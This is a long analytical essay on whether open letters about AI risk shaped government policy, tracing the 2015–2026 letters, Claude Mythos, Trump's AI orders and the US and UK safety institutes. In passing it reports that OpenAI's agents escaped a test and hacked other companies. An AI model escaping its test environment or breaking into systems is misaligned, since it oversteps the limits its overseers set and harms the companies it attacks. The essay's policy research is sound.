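The extreme risks would probably have appeared in some government documents in 2023 even without the statements, because people in the labs and the security world were already testing for them. But a test described in a technical appendix seldom becomes the theme of a summit. Ulnicane found that the debate around the early initiatives was largely about whether to focus on existential or immediate risks. For existential risk to become one side of a public argument among heads of government, people had to hear about it from someone they took seriously. The statements were the most visible source of such warnings that spring, followed by Hinton's interviews after he left Google.

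### Letters without a new product

If open letters can change government policy by themselves, some should have done so when people weren't alarmed by a new product. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a letter that called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial. Its first signatories, more than 150 people, included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the founders of DeepMind. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, but no government seems to have changed its policy within a year. The White House held its first public workshops on AI in mid-2016, a few months after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players.

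On 22 October 2025, the institute released the much more ambitious Superintelligence Statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump. Companies had been talking openly about building superintelligence for months, but no single new model had shocked governments that autumn. No major government adopted the ban, and in December Trump signed an order meant to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws.

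These two failures do not prove that letters are useless without a new product. A ban on superintelligence is a far larger request than money for research, and Trump was unlikely to grant it. In 2015, AI was also too primitive for most politicians to see what there was to regulate. Still, the 2015 letter had most of what people credit for the success of 2023, including famous scientists, a rich and well-known businessman and worldwide press coverage, but it did not coincide with an AI product that ministers could try at home.

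### Mythos, a letter and some telephone calls

In 2026 the Trump administration, which had rejected AI regulation, nearly signed an order on the most powerful models, dropped it, and then signed it. Journalists reported the drafts, phone calls and meetings within days, so the causes of that decision are easier to separate than the causes of government action in 2023.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos. The model had found and exploited security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve soon called an urgent meeting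 to warn Wall Street bank chiefs about the model.

Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by late April White House officials were telling Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about their early plans for an order. On 6 May Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said publicly that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The next day, Mitchell's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that officials had written several drafts and that Trump would probably sign at least one order within two weeks.

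After all this, Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns against AI replacing people, sent Trump the open letter on 15 May. More than 60 of his supporters signed it, including Bannon and the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* counts about three dozen church leaders among them. They wanted mandatory testing and government approval of dangerous models before release. Bannon told Axios that the letter "takes us next level" (*Scoop*, 2026).

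The White House therefore can't have got the idea of an order from the letter. The letter doesn't seem to have sped up the signing either. Mitchell had reported that an order was likely within two weeks, and the White House planned the ceremony for 21 May, exactly two weeks after that report.

Mythos is a much better explanation, although it may not explain everything. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) cites one source who said that officials had been working on a related plan, for the Pentagon to test AI that government bodies use, before Mythos appeared. A plan can make little progress for months until something makes it urgent, as Mythos clearly did.

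The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's adviser on AI in March, had called the president that morning. Kahn (2026) reports similar calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and indicated that he would not oppose it. On the call, he told Trump that voluntary testing could become a licensing system in practice and slow American companies down.

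The calls very probably caused the cancellation. It is unusually clear what would have happened without them, because everyone knew what was planned for that afternoon. The main doubt is whether Trump, who disliked regulation, would have changed his mind anyway, but he had let the invitations go out the day before.

The order he declined to sign was mild. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) analysed a leaked draft, which dealt mostly with the government's own computer security. Under the draft, companies could choose to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release, and mandatory licensing was expressly ruled out. The drafters had therefore already rejected the letter's main request. One source nevertheless dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted" (doomers are people who expect AI to destroy humanity). If others in the White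 House thought so too, the campaigners' support for testing may have made it harder to win backing for even a modest version.

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) found its text nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) identified the most important change as a cut in the period for government access from 90 days to 30. Participation was still voluntary.

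WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* attributes the order's revival to people with access to the president. His chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked with Bessent and the national cyber director to bring it back. Executives at several large AI companies told the administration that their models would only become more powerful and that it could not wait forever. Wiles and Bessent joined a meeting on 1 June, with Sacks on the phone, and Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough of the industry accepted 30 days.

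WIRED does not mention the Humans First letter. Its sources were officials and people familiar with the talks, who may have preferred a story in which insiders settled the matter. Wiles also had to think about Trump's voters, and the letter showed that some of his most loyal supporters wanted more regulation than he was offering. Kahn also cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for such testing and one of its staff had signed the letter, but the White House could have found similar views in other polls. The letter may have reassured Wiles and Bessent that the order would not lose Trump support, though nobody has reported that either of them used it in this way.

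Mythos explains why the White House wanted an order that spring and why the order was about hacking. Private access explains the 12-day delay and the shorter review period. At most, the letter gave some help to officials who already wanted the order.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Eight weeks later, employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

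This modest request helped the letter attract support from inside the AI companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes a tally showing that 546 Anthropic employees had signed, nearly 10 percent of the company, compared with about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google and DeepMind. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, thought the letter understated the danger so that more people would sign. The organisers of the extinction statement had faced the same choice in 2023 and had also kept their text short and their request vague.

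| Letter | Signatories | Request | What surrounded it | Government response within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on AI, January 2015 | Over 150 at first, including Hawking, Musk and DeepMind's founders | Research on reliable and beneficial AI | Public warnings from Hawking and Musk; no widely used chatbot | No visible change of policy |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Prince Harry and many others | A ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Companies openly pursuing superintelligence; no single alarming model | No ban by any major government; a US order against state AI laws |
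| Humans First letter, May 2026 | Over 60 Trump supporters, including about three dozen church leaders | Mandatory testing and approval before release | Mythos; a White House order already in draft | So far, a voluntary order after 18 days |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 1,171 employees of AI companies at an early count, later over 1,300 | US support for international tools to slow AI development | Mythos; a break-in by OpenAI's agents, disclosed a week earlier | So far, a task force in October, after Trump had dismissed calls to slow down |

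The response to the July letter is unclear so far. In September, Trump said that warnings about AI were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Three weeks later, a new task force under the director of national intelligence got 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026). The task force could recommend the tools that the employees wanted or ignore them.

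Even if the government builds those tools, the letter may not be the reason. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the text, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he had also talked with the White House about such tools. When a company lobbies in private and also has its staff sign a public letter, either could explain a later success, but the letter is easier to see than the lobbying.

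### Campaigners choose their moment

People tend to write letters when attention is already rising, which is a further problem with comparing them. The pause letter, for example, appeared two weeks after GPT-4. The July letter followed Mythos in April, Anthropic's call in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, and OpenAI's admission on 21 July that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies. Two days after the July letter, 15 campaigners and researchers led by Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Trump to investigate the hacking (ARI 2026).

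An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the public is anxious about AI in 20 out of 100 months and calm in the other 80. Governments announce an AI policy in 60 percent of the anxious months and 10 percent of the calm ones, whether or not campaigners publish an open letter. Campaigners publish a letter in 50 percent of the anxious months and 5 percent of the calm ones.

| | Anxious months | Calm months | Policies to expect | Share of months with a policy |
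|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a letter | 10 | 4 | 6 + 0.4 = 6.4 | 46% |
| Without a letter | 10 | 76 | 6 + 7.6 = 13.6 | 16% |

The letter has no effect here, but a researcher who compared the two rows would conclude that it nearly triples the chance of a policy. Comparing anxious months only with each other would remove the error, but nobody has a good enough measure of government anxiety to do this properly.

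Sometimes people write a letter because a policy is already planned. Humans First wrote to Trump after newspapers had been reporting for more than a week that he might sign an order, which makes the letter look more effective than it was. People also remember the letters that came before a famous policy and forget the rest. Nor are the letters independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute organised those of 2015, March 2023 and October 2025, and The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists one of the institute's staff among the signatories of the May 2026 letter.

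In these few cases, new capabilities prompted governments to act with little help from a letter, as in Italy in 2023 and Washington in 2026, while letters without an alarming new product achieved little. Letters may have no effect, or they may work only when a government is already worried. If the second explanation is right, a letter would affect when a government acts, which risks it talks about and what it does about them, but not whether it acts.

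### Timing, focus and form

The statements probably changed the timing of government policy only a little. ChatGPT had governments in Rome, Beijing and Brussels working on generative AI by the spring of 2023. Without the statements, the G7 would very likely still have discussed it in May, and governments would still have made a lot of AI policy that year. The statements may have brought some announcements forward by weeks, most likely that of the British summit. But in 2026 Mythos determined the timing of policy, and two or three phone calls disrupted that timetable more than any letter did.

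Of the things the statements might have changed, governments' focus is the most plausible, and the extinction statement probably changed it more than the pause letter did. Governments' early responses to ChatGPT were about privacy, censorship, copyright and disinformation. Extreme risks became prominent in several governments' documents and speeches later in the year. Private warnings from the labs and GPT-4's safety report could have caused some of that shift, but they could not have made it so easy for a president or prime minister to raise the subject in public.

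The American order of 2026 supports this indirectly. It concentrated on hacking because Mythos had demonstrated hacking, and banks didn't need a letter to understand the danger. In 2023 no model had done anything close to catastrophic. Governments had to rely on other people's judgment that the extreme risks were real, so it mattered a great deal who was warning them.

The statements had the least influence on the form of policy. Governments did not pause AI development in 2023 or ban superintelligence in 2025, and Trump's order expressly excluded the mandatory approval that his supporters had asked for. The extinction statement proposed no policy, so it could hardly have shaped the form of one. Governments mostly chose institutes, voluntary agreements and reporting rules, which officials could set up quickly without new laws and the leading companies were willing to accept.

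## Did the statements turn policy away from present harms, or towards what AI companies wanted?

Some critics accept that the statements influenced governments, but think the influence was harmful. They argue that talk of extinction drew officials away from harms that AI was already doing, such as biased decisions, surveillance and worse jobs. They also argue that it gave AI companies a role in policy discussions and encouraged governments to settle for voluntary promises instead of laws. Both are causal claims, so, like the organisers' claims of success, they need evidence about what governments would have done without the statements.

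### The case for distraction

According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024), many researchers who study AI's existing harms complained that the pause letter dwelt on speculative dangers and ignored the damage the industry was already doing. The journal Nature took their side in a June 2023 editorial, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

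In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest academic case that the extinction statement's story drew attention from more pressing problems. They argue that this story spread widely in policymaking, including at the British summit and in the G7's Hiroshima process. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the risks and harms into 14 kinds, from discrimination to environmental damage. The review shows that officials had many present harms to work on, but it does not measure what they worked on before or after the statements.

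If the statements turned policy away from present harms, staff, money and meetings should have moved from those harms to extreme risks afterwards, or present harms should have gained less than they otherwise would have. A falling share of attention is not enough to show this. A ministry might have 10 AI officials, 6 of whom work on discrimination and jobs. If it hires 10 more after the extinction statement, all to work on extreme risks, the share working on present harms drops from 60 percent to 30, but the same 6 people still work on them. Present harms have lost nothing if the ministry would have hired nobody without the statement, but they have lost 6 posts if it would have hired 10 people anyway and divided them as before.

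### Three experiments on the public

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe make people worry less about present harms. The experiments involved 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

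Each participant read either no news headlines or five with short introductions, on a randomly assigned topic: existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how great their impact would be. Only the third study included all three ratings.

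The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
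| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Six of the seven changes are rises, but only the February rise is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The only fall, in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and the larger June study did not reproduce it. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

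This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI, but it is much weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate both dangers as very serious, while a minister has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the result leaves open what happened to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Public concern may not have influenced officials anyway. Schiff's study of Congress, for example, found that the public's messages about AI ethics did not shift what members said about it.

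The experiments also took place in 2024, when many participants had presumably already heard that AI might kill everyone. They measured the effect of five more headlines, which may be smaller than the effect of first hearing the idea.

### What officials worked on

The Bletchley summit is the critics' best example. Three of its four discussions of risk covered misuse, sudden advances in capability and loss of control, and only the fourth covered matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government had said beforehand that it would leave bias and misinformation to national laws and to international talks already under way. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords later said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

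But the summit lasted only two days. Although the taskforce was a larger commitment, it was originally meant to build computing capacity and raise productivity, so its shift to safety did not divert resources from research on discrimination. The white paper had already left bias and surveillance to existing regulators in March, two months before the extinction statement.

In Washington, the executive order included long passages on civil rights and workers. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, two of which were about journalism and election deepfakes. Three ideas dominated the testimony: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and it should serve American values and interests. Leach thinks these ideas led the senators to neglect existing harms. She therefore agrees with the critics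 about the neglect, but she blames optimism about AI more than fear of it. Her study is one person's reading of the transcripts, and she was looking for industry influence.

State governments paid even less attention to extinction. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports by 18 state AI committees, all but one from 2023 or later. 61 percent of the reports mentioned discrimination or toxic content. None discussed AI pursuing goals of its own, though 48 percent of the research documents used for comparison did. State committees deal with schools, hiring and public services, so they would probably have concentrated on present harms with or without the statements.

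For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06 to 1.70 percent of the total, and the share of AI speeches that discussed work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches that discussed both AI and work therefore rose from about 0.2 percent of all speeches to nearly 0.6 percent.

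That is hard to reconcile with a lasting distraction. But the data start after ChatGPT's release, so there is no earlier baseline, and attention to the subject might have grown faster without the statements. Not all these speeches were about harm, either. Investment and wider adoption made up 55 percent of the responses that speakers proposed, while regulation or restriction made up only 22 percent. Hope of economic growth may have drawn more attention away from protecting workers than fear of extinction did.

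A Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), has an earlier baseline. It classified 74 newspaper opinion pieces published between 2000 and October 2023. After ChatGPT came out, articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones. Politicians wrote 14 of the pieces, and none of theirs was about long-term risk. The numbers are small, though, and most of the politicians' articles did not discuss risk at all.

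Foundations also kept funding work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for efforts to deal with AI's present harms. This funding is not government policy, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings had drawn support away from such work.

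The charge that the statements distracted from present harms fits the British summit fairly well, because its organisers had to choose a theme and chose extreme risks. Beyond the summit, there is little sign that governments gave present harms less attention. The best evidence would be records of how many officials worked on each subject before and after May 2023, but nobody has published them.

### The argument, premise by premise

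Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the distraction argument in formal steps. The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It helps companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
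- It leads politicians to write bills about future systems.

The second premise is that talk that has these effects distracts from real harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention away from present harms.

They found little support for the argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the dangers of their products. Politicians continued to propose rules on deepfakes, bias and fraud. Even where the effects exist, attention to future harms need not reduce attention to present ones, because rules on present harms may also reduce future ones. They concede that some trade-offs are possible. For example,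 cleaning training data may reduce bias but do little to stop a system from escaping human control.

Most of the paper's evidence shows that governments did not abandon present harms. The paper does not show that those harms received as much attention as they would have without the statements, which is much harder to establish. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which would not want people to see the pause letter as a distraction.

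The comparison with tobacco also raises a difficulty for the second charge, that the statements turned policy towards what AI companies wanted. Cigarette companies spent decades denying that their product killed people, so it seems odd that AI companies would gain from saying that theirs might kill everyone. Critics answer that such a large and technical danger makes the people who build AI look indispensable to anyone who wants to control it.

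### Did the statements give the companies their influence?

If the critics are right, we would expect AI companies to have gained access to governments after the statements appeared, and the governments most worried about extinction to have demanded the least from those companies.

The first prediction fits the extinction statement poorly. Company heads had already visited the White House, the Senate and Downing Street before the statement came out. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), the three who met Sunak argued that Britain could lead an international summit, an idea that a House of Lords committee had raised in 2018. This supports the critics' suspicion that companies helped to shape the summit, but the prime minister was already listening to them before the statement.

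The pause letter came early enough to have prompted these invitations. If it did, the result was odd, because the signatories had asked the companies to stop training larger models and governments responded by asking the companies for advice. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 were reason enough to invite the companies, and some of the private contacts in Britain dated from 2022, before the letter.

AI companies were prominent at the summit. Their executives joined the discussions at Bletchley, and Sunak interviewed Musk on stage in London afterwards. More than a hundred organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Sunak could have invited more of them without giving up the theme of extreme risks, so the guest list reflects his government's choices as well as the extinction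 statement.

Critics also point to Britain's refusal to rush into regulation. In his October speech, Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His argument turned a warning about poorly understood dangers into a reason to wait, as the critics would predict. But the government had already decided in March to avoid new laws, so the extinction statement did not cause his reluctance, though it may have given him a better argument for that policy and an institute to announce in place of a law.

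The critics' argument fits the EU poorly. Von der Leyen read out the extinction statement while urging the Parliament and governments to finish a binding law. The three governments that asked for self-regulation that autumn did not do so out of fear of extinction.

Companies had other arguments for light rules. Leach found that industry witnesses in the Senate appealed to innovation, small businesses and competition with China. IBM's chief privacy officer wanted rules for particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. These arguments are at least as persuasive if nobody believes AI could cause human extinction. The kinds of industry influence that Wei and colleagues studied also didn't depend on either statement.

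### The organisers and SB 1047

The organisers of both statements wanted binding rules, not just promises. The pause letter asked for regulators and liability. In 2024, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the most expensive AI models, and the Future of Life Institute supported it. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules and caused catastrophic harm.

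OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Swoboda and colleagues report that he was concerned it would burden the state's AI companies and objected that it overlooked the risks of smaller models. Newsom did sign several bills on deepfakes and other fake content.

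This episode counts against both charges. A bill about catastrophic risks failed while bills about present harms became law, and the people who had warned of extinction were fighting several of the largest AI companies over binding rules.

The companies may still have benefited even though the organisers were sincere, which is a weaker but more plausible charge than regulatory capture. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 the next year. The statement was vague enough for executives to sign without committing themselves to any law, and signing may have made them look responsible to ministers who were deciding whether to trust their promises.

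### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In 2025 Sunak became a paid, part-time senior adviser to Anthropic, whose chief executive he had met at Downing Street two years earlier. The job can easily look like a reward for a summit that suited the company.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which vetted former ministers' new jobs, accepted in its *Business Appointment Application* (2025) that Sunak's policies could be seen as benefiting Anthropic. But the Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made specifically about the company, and he had never met it one-to-one as prime minister. The committee concluded that nobody could reasonably see the Anthropic job as a reward. Sunak said that Anthropic first approached him after he had stepped down as leader of the opposition, and that he would give his pay to a charity he and his wife had founded. The committee advised him not to lobby the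 British government for the company until two years after he left office.

The committee relied largely on what Sunak and the Cabinet Office told it, so its conclusion does not prove that he never thought about a future job. But the appointment is weak evidence about his motives in 2023, because it is about as likely if he acted from conviction as if he was hoping for a job. Companies often hire former prime ministers for their contacts and knowledge of world politics, and Sunak also took advisory posts at Microsoft and Goldman Sachs in 2025. A company that stresses safety would also have an obvious reason to recruit a politician who sincerely feared advanced AI. A message from 2023 about future work, or a decision that favoured Anthropic over its rivals, would be far stronger evidence, but neither has come to light.

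## Did the policies of 2023 last?

In November 2023, the apparent results of the statements were a summit, a presidential order and two new institutes. By February 2025, the order was no longer in force, and the British government was removing the word "safety" from its institute's name. Because the answer depends on the date, this section follows each policy to the end of 2026.

### What the executive order left behind

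Many of the deadlines in Biden's order fell within a year, so agencies had finished much of the work before his successor could cancel the order. According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies had completed every action due in the first year, more than a hundred of them. Developers had sent the Commerce Department the required reports. Agencies had hired over 250 AI specialists and written a framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA.

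The White House published this list six days before a presidential election. Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* gives a more cautious count. Researchers split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence that agencies had met them. After 90 days they could confirm 11 of the 21 that the White House claimed to have completed, and after 180 days they could confirm 49 of 69. Agencies may well have met some of the others without publishing anything. Stanford HAI last updated the results in June 2024, so the count does not cover the final months.

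Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Republican platform had promised. In the Federal Register (2025), the order appears deep in a list of more than 70 cancelled actions, between an order on COVID vaccination and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the introduction, Trump complains about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not about AI.

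Revoking an order does not undo what officials have already done. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) found that Trump's budget office kept most of Biden's rules on how agencies use and buy AI. The office replaced both of Biden's memos in April 2025, but agencies still had to appoint a chief AI officer and test high-impact systems before using them. The compliance deadline moved from December 2024 to April 2026.

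GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, lists 94 government-wide AI requirements in effect that July. They come from laws Congress passed between 2020 and 2022, Trump's orders, and guidance from the budget office.

Most of what survived therefore concerned the government's own use of AI, which neither statement mentioned. The duty to report large training runs, the part of the order closest to the pause letter, lost its basis when Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when the White House reviewed progress at the end of October.

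### The American institute gets two new names

Revoking Biden's order did not close the AI safety institute, because the order had not created it. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

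The centre stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and would still test models under voluntary agreements with companies. It also got new jobs, such as assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

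That list leaves out losing control of AI, which Biden's order had covered. Lutnick introduced the list with "such as", so the centre could still research loss of control, but its staff might first have to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa saw a much sharper break, writing in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that NIST had told scientists who worked with the centre to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Their views differ because the testing of new models continued while the broader research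 on safety and fairness lost its official backing.

The testing grew for about a year. The institute had signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre renegotiated them to suit the new administration. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models could do.

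Then Claude Mythos made testing a priority for the White House, and the centre began to lose control of testing. In June, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The order Trump signed that month put the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, in charge of setting a secret threshold for hacking ability and deciding which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised this arrangement because no outside expert could catch the agency's mistakes.

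The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job (TechNews, *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數*, 2026). On 3 August a White House official said that the details of the voluntary hacking tests were final, but not how the government would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The NSA took a key role in the programme, and its deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

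By October the centre had its second new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump ordered all agencies in September to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November the Associated Press found that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Another version of the AP story calls the centre "tiny" and adds that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

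It is hard to tell how much testing the centre still does. The White House had not published its testing framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It later refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite reaching an agreement with it that month (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The American government probably tests models for hacking ability more seriously now than anyone there planned to in 2023, but the institute founded that year no longer seems to be in charge.

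### The British institute under three prime ministers

Britain's institute has faced fewer difficulties. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after Britain and the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit. Rachovitsa sees the renaming and Britain's refusal to sign as part of a turn towards Trump's priorities. She found that the institute had replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public material and dropped references to unequal outcomes.

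In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former senior AI risk manager at the institute, gives a friendlier account of the new name, saying it reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, including cybersecurity. Either way, the institute moved away from present harms such as discrimination. The change of president explains this much better than the extinction statement, which critics would have blamed if the move had come in the summer of 2023. Trump had just taken office, and the statement was almost two years old.

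By late 2025 Rachovitsa considered the institute the only well-resourced body of its kind, with the largest team in the world. Keeping such a team is difficult for a civil service. Wallich describes rigid promotion rules and long security checks that can keep experts new to Britain out of classified discussions. The institute avoided some of these problems by piloting a faster way to hire specialists. Wallich and a colleague also developed training on advanced AI that has reached over 400 civil servants.

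The institute has kept its good access to models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access, according to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*. They attribute this to trust in the institute. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may also have helped.

This access still depends on the companies' goodwill. Labour won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but *From Turing to Tomorrow* found that the party had not done so by July 2025. When Andy Burnham became prime minister a year later, Cavanaugh and Singer described the tools he had inherited. They mentioned the institute, a fund for British AI companies and a research agency, but no law regulating those developers.

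Burnham took office in July 2026 with other priorities, above all moving power and investment out of London. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that countries had "a narrow window to decide whether they shape AI or get shaped by it". Cavanaugh and Singer also defend the institute mainly as a source of leverage over the United States and China, and as good for security and growth. They want the government to support it, so they chose arguments that might appeal to a new prime minister, and they evidently did not think the risk of extinction was one of them.

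### From Bletchley to Delhi

The titles of the summits show how the agenda changed. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit followed in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. Each host chose its own theme, and France and India were more interested in AI's economic benefits than in its existential risks.

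The Seoul summit, like Bletchley, still focused on risk. Britain and South Korea announced there that 16 companies had promised to identify, assess and manage the risks of their models. The main statement at the Paris summit was about inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain refused to sign it, even though it had started the series of summits only 15 months earlier.

Two projects that grew out of Bletchley have depended less on the host's preferences. One is the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science. Britain proposed the report at the summit, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both 2023 statements, chaired the first full edition in 2025, with about 100 experts contributing. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, sent representatives to its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. The report is the closest of all the products of 2023 to the panel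 of experts that von der Leyen had asked for.

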